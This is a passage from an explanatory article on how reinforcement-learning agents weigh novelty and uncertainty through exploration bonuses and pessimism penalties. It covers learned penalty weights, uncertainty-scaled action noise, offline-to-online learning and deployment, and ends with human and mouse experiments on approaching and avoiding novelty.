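Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent follows a maxmin rule over its most probable world models. In the example, the world with the bad result has a probability of 70%, so it is always among those models. The agent never tries the unknown action on its own, however large N is, and relies on its mentor to do so.

### Learning the weight during training

Outside such examples, designers rarely know p, L or N. Some algorithms therefore adjust λ using something they can measure.

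In *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin and Celiktutan (2023) measure how far off the agent's value estimates are. Their agent has several value networks and scores an action by the networks' average estimate minus β times the average distance between their estimates. If two networks estimate 10 and 6, then β = 0.25 gives 8 − 0.25 × 4 = 7, and β = 0.5 gives 6, the lower of the two estimates. Many algorithms always use the lower estimate, which is the same as fixing β at 0.5.

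To learn β, the algorithm estimates the value of each recorded action in two ways. The first is the networks' direct estimate. The second is the reward plus the discounted, penalized value of the action the policy would take next, which tends to be too high because the policy tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated. If the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the next action's penalized value is 6, the second estimate is 6.4. The algorithm raises β if the direct estimate is lower than this, say 6, and lowers β if it is higher, say 7. The penalty grows until it cancels the optimizer's curse on average.

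This works only if the direct estimates are right on average, and Cetin and Celiktutan accept that this may not be true for deep networks. But they found that the error varied between tasks, stages of training and even runs of the same algorithm with different random seeds, so no fixed penalty could have suited every case.

To encourage exploration, the policy trains with an uncertainty penalty whose weight is β minus a shift that falls steadily from 0.5 to 0. The agent seeks uncertainty only when β is smaller than the shift. If β is 0.5, the shift at first only cancels the penalty. The table shows average scores on 12 control tasks in which the agent sees only images.

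| Penalty | After 1.5 million frames | After 3 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (DrQv2) | 545 | not listed |
| Learned | 620 | 720 |
| Learned, with decaying shift | 640 | 744 |

At 1.5 million frames, learning the penalty accounts for about four-fifths of the gain.

In *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) instead set the weight according to the agent's performance. They compared an optimistic and a pessimistic version of one algorithm, with ten runs each. The optimistic version did better on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and the pessimistic version did better on Hopper, a one-legged one. Their method therefore uses a bandit algorithm, which picks a weight, measures how well the agent does and favours the weights that work. This method outperformed methods with a fixed weight across a series of control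 tasks.

Recent performance is an imperfect guide because exploration often improves results only much later. The bandit also has to try bad weights to identify them, so this method doesn't suit an agent that has only recorded data or one that can do damage.

Moskovitz and colleagues also describe an earlier algorithm, optimistic actor-critic, that uses both signs at once. It uses an upper bound on value to decide what to explore and a lower bound to update its value estimates. The agent then tries an overrated action without inflating the values it learns from.

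### Exploring only where the agent is unsure

A robot that has learned to take one good step must repeat it before it can learn the second. A bonus can pull it away from the first step, and constant random noise can trip it. Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis (2026), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Exploration*, therefore use u to set how much the agent's actions vary. Their method, ADEU, draws each action from a distribution centred on what the policy recommends, with a spread that increases with u. The agent follows its policy closely in familiar states and experiments in unfamiliar ones, but the method does not draw it toward unfamiliar states.

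Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis tested this on a grid of 1,500 by 1,500 cells with a single safe path to the goal. Agents with random exploration or a novelty bonus never got far. ADEU learned the path in 4,515 episodes, while an ensemble with an upper confidence bound needed 16,800. The task suits ADEU because every correct step earns a higher reward than the last, so the agent has no reason to leave the path it already knows. For other tasks, they add occasional episodes with a constant spread, in case the known path is a poor one.

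They also used the same two signals in both ways on simulated robots. The scores are averages over 15 runs and all of training.

| Signal | Use | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | Spread | 745 | 1,072 | 313 |
| RND | Bonus | 1 | −2,658 | 85 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread | 413 | 1,134 | 512 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Bonus | 355 | 585 | 89 |
| None | Constant spread | 564 | 345 | 86 |

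Both signals worked better as a spread than as a bonus, though on Walker the ensemble did worse than no signal. The spread is 0.2 times the logistic function of u, and since u is never negative, it stays between 0.1 and 0.2. The constant version uses 0.2 everywhere. ADEU's advantage over the constant version therefore comes from adding less noise in familiar states rather than more in new ones.

A cautious variant divides u by the state's expected safety cost, so the agent sticks to its policy where mistakes would do more harm. Another variant uses only the safety cost. The next table comes from a version of the grid with cells the agent should not enter.

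| Method | Mean reward | Best reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | 210 | 739 | 0.34 |
| Novelty bonus | 267 | 780 | 0.55 |
| Upper confidence bound | 12,605 | 65,687 | 0.10 |
| ADEU, uncertainty only | 59,865 | 104,487 | 0.01 |
| ADEU, cost only | 7 | 7 | 0.00 |
| ADEU, both | 19,255 | 85,087 | 0.00 |

Considering both removed the violations but cut the mean reward by two-thirds. The ADEU agents also had an advantage because they started with a safe policy for the cells next to the forbidden ones, and sticking to the policy in dangerous places is safe only if the policy is safe there.

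### Starting with a penalty and relaxing it

An agent that trains on recorded data and then continues online moves from conditions that usually favour a penalty for novelty to ones that favour a bonus. Some methods, such as value-incentivized preference optimization, switch the sign between the two stages. But an abrupt switch can hurt performance if the online stage turns out to be short.

*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) analyses when an agent should be optimistic or pessimistic in multi-armed bandit problems. An optimistic agent explores too much when few rounds remain, and a pessimistic agent explores too little when many remain.

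Their algorithm, OTO, sets an exploration budget. Let s be the lower confidence bound of the machine that a pessimist would choose at the start, and let ε be an average loss per round that the designer tolerates. With T rounds in total, the agent makes the optimistic choice if

εT − Σ(s − ℓ) > 0

and the pessimistic choice otherwise. The sum covers every optimistic choice so far and the one the agent is considering, and ℓ is the current lower bound of the machine in question. Suppose s = 0.5, ε = 0.02 and an untested machine has ℓ = 0. Each try then takes 0.5 from the budget. With ten rounds the budget is 0.2, so the agent can't afford a single try. With a thousand rounds it is 20, enough for 39 tries even if ℓ never rises. If the machine proves good, ℓ does rise, and the earlier tries become cheaper in retrospect.

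OTO therefore explores early and turns cautious if the budget runs out. If the number of rounds, T, is unknown, the agent starts by assuming two and doubles its estimate whenever the actual number exceeds it, which produces short bursts of exploration. A larger ε allows more loss relative to the policy that produced the data, up to εT, but reduces the extra regret relative to the best machine, since that regret is proportional to 1/ε.

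In one simulation, ten machines with 200 records each paid 0.5 on average and ten machines without records paid 0.25. Pessimism did better over both 200 and 2,000 rounds. When one of the machines without records paid 0.75 instead, pessimism still did better over 200 rounds, but optimism did better over 2,000.

Sentenac and colleagues found the same pattern with real advertising data, where each "machine" was a model for predicting which advertisement a user would click. When a new model was better than the current one, pessimism worked better over 3,000 displays and optimism worked better over 300,000. When the current model was the best, pessimism worked better at both lengths. OTO came close to the better of the two each time. Choosing the model that best predicted held-out records did worse than all three algorithms, because the current model had selected the advertisements in those records.

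With neural networks, the starting point also matters. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) argue that further training should preserve whichever is stronger, the pretrained policy or the dataset, while leaving the agent able to learn. Their predictions matched the results in 45 of 63 cases and were the opposite of the results in only three. This suggests that designers should relax a penalty more slowly if it has produced a strong policy.

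The right balance also depends on whether the online task is new. In *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, the least cautious policy did best when the rewards and dynamics had changed, while the most cautious did best on the original task. The least cautious policy is "optimistic" only relative to the others, since it maximizes predicted reward, which corresponds to λ = 0. The paper's HiP3 method trains a pool of policies with different balances between predicted reward and familiarity. Online, a bandit algorithm picks one of them at each step, depending on the state, and trains it further. The bandit adds a bonus for policies it has rarely tried in similar states, so the weight on novelty is positive in the choice between policies. HiP3 had the best average on D4RL for both familiar and new tasks, but it has to let the less cautious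 policies act to evaluate them.

### What changes at deployment

In the worked example, N counts only the rounds in which the agent can act on what it has learned. Training may include millions of these rounds. A deployed agent that no longer updates can use a discovery only until its current task ends or its memory runs out. If every task is a single decision, N is 1 and the correct bonus is zero, no matter how many tasks follow. If a task has ten steps and the agent remembers them, a bonus of 2.7 is still correct at the first step, but it should fall to zero by the last.

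A bonus that stays in place after training can do harm. If the agent adds λu at each decision but its counts are frozen along with everything else, u never falls. In the three-action example at the start, a frozen agent with λ = +1 would choose B every time. If the averages are accurate, it would earn 0.50 per decision instead of the 0.65 it would earn from C, and it would learn nothing from the exploration.

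If the designers added the bonus to the reward instead, deleting the formula after training doesn't help, because the policy has already learned to seek novelty. The robot experiments offer some evidence of this. Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis measured every score with exploration switched off, yet the agents trained on reward plus an RND bonus still averaged 1 on Walker and −2,658 on Ant. The bonus may have been far too large for these tasks, and the averages include half-trained agents, so the scores aren't a clean test of finished policies. Dai and colleagues' results with language models also suggest this, since a bonus improved accuracy only if its weight fell during training.

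These tests measured only lost reward. In real use, a policy that still seeks novelty would also spend more time in situations its developers never tested, where its value estimates are least reliable.

Designers can avoid the problem by keeping exploration out of the values that the policy learns, as UCB1 does, or by using a spread like ADEU's and setting it to zero after training. They have more reason to keep a penalty after training, because inflated estimates and aversion to bad surprises justify it even if the agent learns nothing later. But the agent then has to keep computing u on inputs unlike its training data, where u may be wrong.

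Many deployed systems learn only through occasional updates, which their developers make using data collected since the last release. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* calls exploration with few updates a middle ground between offline and online learning. A discovery can then help the next version even if the current one can't use it. But giving every copy a novelty bonus is a wasteful way to make discoveries. If a frozen agent tries the unknown action for a thousand users before the next update, the average total loss is 400, even though a single trial would have revealed the answer. Developers would do better to run a few deliberate trials with people who have agreed to take part, and leave the bonus out of the version everyone else uses.

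## How people and animals weigh novelty

Daniel Berlyne proposed that moderate novelty attracts people and animals, while extreme novelty repels them. A learner that behaves this way has no fixed λ. It might, for example, add u − u² to an action's value. This term is +0.25 when u is 0.5 and −0.75 when u is 1.5.

The proposal has held up only in part. Later experiments have found that novelty can both attract and repel, often the same individual, but the amount of novelty alone doesn't determine which response is stronger.

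### Exploring without earning

In most experiments on exploration, every choice can also earn money, so a person who avoids an unknown option may just prefer a good known one. Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy (2026) separated exploring from earning in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*. Their game had four tables, each with two decks of cards in two colours. Players had to learn which deck on each table held more of a given colour. On each turn they chose between two of the tables and turned over one card at the chosen table, without earning anything. After a random number of turns, players were told the winning colour and earned $0.25 for each table on which they then picked the right deck.

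The analysis covers 194 people, who played up to 18 rounds over four sessions. Together they played nearly 2,600 rounds with an average of about 54 choices, so the data contain roughly 140,000 choices. Abir and colleagues compared random choice with three strategies:

- *Information gain*: pick the table where the next card should reduce uncertainty the most.
- *Uncertainty*: pick the table where it is least clear which deck is better.
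- *Exposure*: pick the table with the fewest cards seen so far.

Information gain is the best of these for learning from the next card, but it takes the most computation. Uncertainty predicted people's choices best. It described 125 players better than information gain did, while information gain better described 58.

Surprisingly, players tended to pick the table where they had already seen more cards, whereas a bonus based on counts would have favored the table where they had seen fewer. Simulated agents that followed uncertainty showed the same tendency as the players. If a table's two decks are nearly alike, the agent remains uncertain about them even after seeing many cards, so it keeps going back.

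### Avoidance when everything is uncertain

Abir and colleagues measured uncertainty about a table as

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability that a particular deck is the better one. This is 0.69 if the player knows nothing and 0 if the player is certain. People chose the more uncertain table as long as the two tables' values added up to less than about 1.28, out of a possible 1.39. Above that threshold, which covered about 22% of choices, they chose the table they already knew more about. A total of 1.28 corresponds to being about 66% sure of the better deck on each table.

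The result resembles Berlyne's curve, but here the same table could attract or repel depending on the alternative. Players were drawn to a completely unknown table if they were 90% sure about the other one, but avoided it if they were only 70% sure. Fear of bad news can't explain this, because no card could bring bad news.

The researchers think players avoided uncertainty to spare their limited memory and attention. Their evidence is indirect, because high overall uncertainty also makes a choice harder, so decision times can't show whether avoidance saves effort. They looked at how often players chose the same table twice in a row. These repeat choices were faster, and players who made more of them also avoided uncertainty more. Confusion seems an unlikely explanation, because when players hadn't visited the tables for a while and had probably forgotten some cards, their choices became more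 random rather than more cautious.

One reviewer doubted that the task added much, since people had behaved similarly in earlier experiments and other researchers had already shown that mental limits affect exploration. Abir and colleagues replied that people explore little in those experiments because they want to earn rewards. Their own task produced far more exploratory choices, enough to tell the strategies apart.

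The other reviewer pointed out that two tables can't differ much in uncertainty when their total uncertainty is high. At the threshold, the widest possible gap is between a table the player knows nothing about and one the player is 73% sure of. The researchers answered that total uncertainty and the difference in uncertainty are not correlated, so one regression can include both. This justifies the regression, but it doesn't show whether people would avoid an option that was much more uncertain than the other. Total uncertainty is also highest early in a round. The result held after correcting for the turn number, but the researchers agreed that a better test would raise uncertainty in the middle of a round.

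The second reviewer also changed one of the conclusions. In an earlier version, Abir and colleagues found no sign that avoidance hurt learning. The reviewer suggested analysing the players' habits together, and this showed that the people who were best at approaching uncertainty also avoided it most when total uncertainty was high. Among players equally inclined to approach, those who avoided more did slightly worse on the test. The researchers still write in their abstract that avoidance "did not impair learning", which is true only without adjusting for the inclination to approach. They didn't measure whether the saved effort was worth the loss in learning, so the claim that the strategy is rational remains a hypothesis.

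### Novelty attracts while uncertainty repels

The tables in that game were all equally new, so it could only test uncertainty. Cockburn, Man and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and uncertainty interact to regulate the balance between exploration and exploitation*, separated uncertainty from novelty. In a brain scanner, 32 people visited 20 imaginary casinos and made about 20 choices in each. Every choice was between two slot machines that each paid $1 or nothing. Each casino had two machines that looked new and three that people had seen in earlier casinos. The payout rates changed from one casino to the next, so people could recognize a machine without knowing how well it now paid.

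When two machines had about the same estimated payout, people chose a novel machine over a familiar one about 60% of the time. Between two familiar machines, they chose the more uncertain one only about 44% of the time. In a replication with 79 people, the figures were about 56% and 46%.

The two preferences also changed in opposite directions during a visit. At the start, about half the people sought uncertain machines and half avoided them. Avoidance then grew toward the end, as the value of information predicts. But novel machines became more attractive toward the end, and Cockburn and colleagues know of no theory in which that is the right response.

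They explain it with a model in which novelty raises a machine's starting estimate and blocks the effect of uncertainty on its score. Suppose a familiar machine has an estimate of 0.50 and a novel one starts at 0.55. If uncertainty has no effect early on, the novel machine leads by 0.05. If uncertainty later takes 0.20 off the familiar machine's score, the lead grows to 0.25, although the attraction of novelty hasn't changed.

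A separate novelty bonus at each decision would produce almost the same choices as an inflated starting estimate. In simulations, analyzing choices alone identified the correct mechanism only 54% of the time. But the two mechanisms differ after the payout, because a person with an inflated estimate is more disappointed by a loss. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that tracks the gap between expected and actual reward, reflected this extra disappointment. In that region and another that tracks value, inflated estimates explained the activity better at 778 measured points, and a separate bonus explained it better at 94. *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, an imaging study from 2008, had also found that people's choices fit a model with higher starting values for novel items.

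An inflated starting value takes little computation, but the learner can't withdraw it when time runs short. A bonus calculated at each decision can adapt to the time left.

### People and pure randomness

If people are drawn to novelty regardless of its usefulness, they could also be vulnerable to the noisy TV problem. Modirshanechi and colleagues tested this with a maze of 58 images. Clicking one of three disks below an image led to another image, and people had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Partway along the route, one of the disks led into a region of 50 images where most clicks jumped to another of the 50 at random, but one disk always led back out.

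People could realistically reach only one of the three goals, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. This goal was worth 2 francs for 21 of the 57 people in the analysis, 3 francs for 19, and 4 francs for 17. Those who had found the 2-franc goal spent the most time in the random region on later attempts, and their searches didn't get shorter with experience. Poor memory doesn't explain this, because 30 of the 57 could draw the entire route to the goal afterwards.

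The researchers fitted four learning algorithms that differed only in what they rewarded besides the money: novelty, surprise, information gain or nothing. The novelty-seeking algorithm described most people best. It predicted over 40% of their clicks on the first attempt and over 60% on the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

People seem to be drawn to randomness much as novelty-seeking algorithms are. However, the 2-franc group had some reason to keep looking, since they knew that better goals existed and couldn't know that these were practically unreachable. The 4-franc group provides clearer evidence, because some of them still explored the random region even though they had nothing better to find. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare this behaviour to endless scrolling on social media. They regard the algorithms with an internal reward, which had 27 adjustable parameters, as summaries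 of the data more than as theories of how people think.

### Mice and a new object

Nothing in these games could hurt the players, whereas an unfamiliar object might be dangerous to a mouse. In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) let 26 mice get used to an arena and then put a new object in it. Every mouse began by approaching the object nose first, with its tail pointing away from it, and then retreating. Some later began to linger near the object with their tails exposed, while others never did. The differences lasted into the second day, when the time a mouse spent near the object correlated at 0.87 with its time on the first.

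A curve like Berlyne's can't explain this by itself, because the object was equally new to all the mice. In another test, nine mice found an object they already knew in a place where they didn't expect it. They also approached cautiously at first but soon relaxed. So surprise was enough to trigger the initial caution, while the object's newness prolonged it.

Mice that released more dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the tail of the striatum kept away from the object more. When the researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that lead there, mice engaged with the object more than untreated mice did.

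In Akiti and colleagues' model, a mouse starts with a guess about how dangerous the object is. The guess shrinks with each harmless visit, but meanwhile the mouse learns to associate the area around the object with the danger it has guessed. Expected danger near the object therefore rises before it falls. If the peak stays below the mouse's limit, the mouse eventually relaxes. Otherwise, it stays away and never finds out that the object is harmless. An agent with λ = −1 gets stuck in the same way when it stops trying action B.

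### Expecting danger or disliking risk

The timid mice didn't stay away completely, though. Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, note that they kept returning at a lower rate, which the earlier model doesn't explain. They classify 12 of the mice as brave, five as intermediate and nine as timid. In their model, a mouse believes that a predator may notice it, and that the chance of this at step k of a visit is

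h_k = 1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃)…(1 − θ_k)

The mouse is unsure of each θ, a number between 0 and 1, and revises its estimate after every safe visit. If every θ is 0.2, the chance is 20% at the second step and 49% at the fourth. Short, safe visits make longer ones look safer. If they reduce θ₂ to 0.05, for example, the chance at the fourth step drops to 39%.

An exploration bonus draws the mouse to the object. The bonus runs down during visits and builds up again while the mouse is away, so the mouse keeps coming back. A brave mouse starts with a low estimate of the danger and readily revises it, so its visits soon get longer. A timid mouse has a high estimate that it is slow to revise. It makes only short visits, and its bonus runs down before its beliefs change much. Under the model, even the most timid mouse would eventually relax, but this could take a very long time, and the experiment ended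 too early to test this.

Mice in the model can also differ in risk aversion. A risk-averse mouse judges a plan by the average of its worst outcomes, such as the worst half. If it believes that a visit has a 10% chance of death, death makes up 20% of that worst half. It therefore behaves like a risk-neutral mouse that believes the chance is 20%. Shen and Dayan couldn't tell from the data whether a mouse was more risk-averse or believed the danger was greater. Differences in belief alone could account for all 26 mice, but differences in risk aversion alone could not.

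Under the two explanations, the mice would behave differently after learning. If both discover that the true chance is 10%, the risk-neutral mouse becomes bolder, while the risk-averse one keeps acting as if the chance were 20%. The same distinction matters in designing a cautious agent, because evidence should reduce a penalty for expected harm but needn't change an aversion to risk.

### Can an agent learn from these habits?

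The best response to novelty depends on the environment, so a common habit isn't necessarily the best one. The timid mice were wrong about the object, but the same caution could save their lives where new things are often dangerous. Shen and Dayan cite studies finding that fish from waters with many predators inspect a predator more often than fish from safer waters do, but from farther away. Copying either group's caution would make sense only for an agent that faces similar dangers.

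Some human responses to novelty may also come from mental limits that a program doesn't share. If people avoid uncertainty to spare their memory, a program that stores every card exactly doesn't need to do the same. People's growing taste for novelty at the end of a casino visit looks like a side effect of a low-effort mental shortcut. A designer would want to leave that effect out.

The experiments are more useful for suggesting designs to test. All the mice began with short visits from which they could quickly retreat, and in Shen and Dayan's model these visits provide evidence about longer ones. An artificial agent could also use brief contact to learn about longer contact, wherever brief contact is much safer and the risks of the two are related.

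A habit that evolution has favoured may not be best for the individual that has it. Shen and Dayan suggest that a population may benefit from having both bold and cautious members, because the cautious can learn by watching what happens to the bold. In such a population, no single degree of caution is right for every member, and the bold members bear most of the risk.
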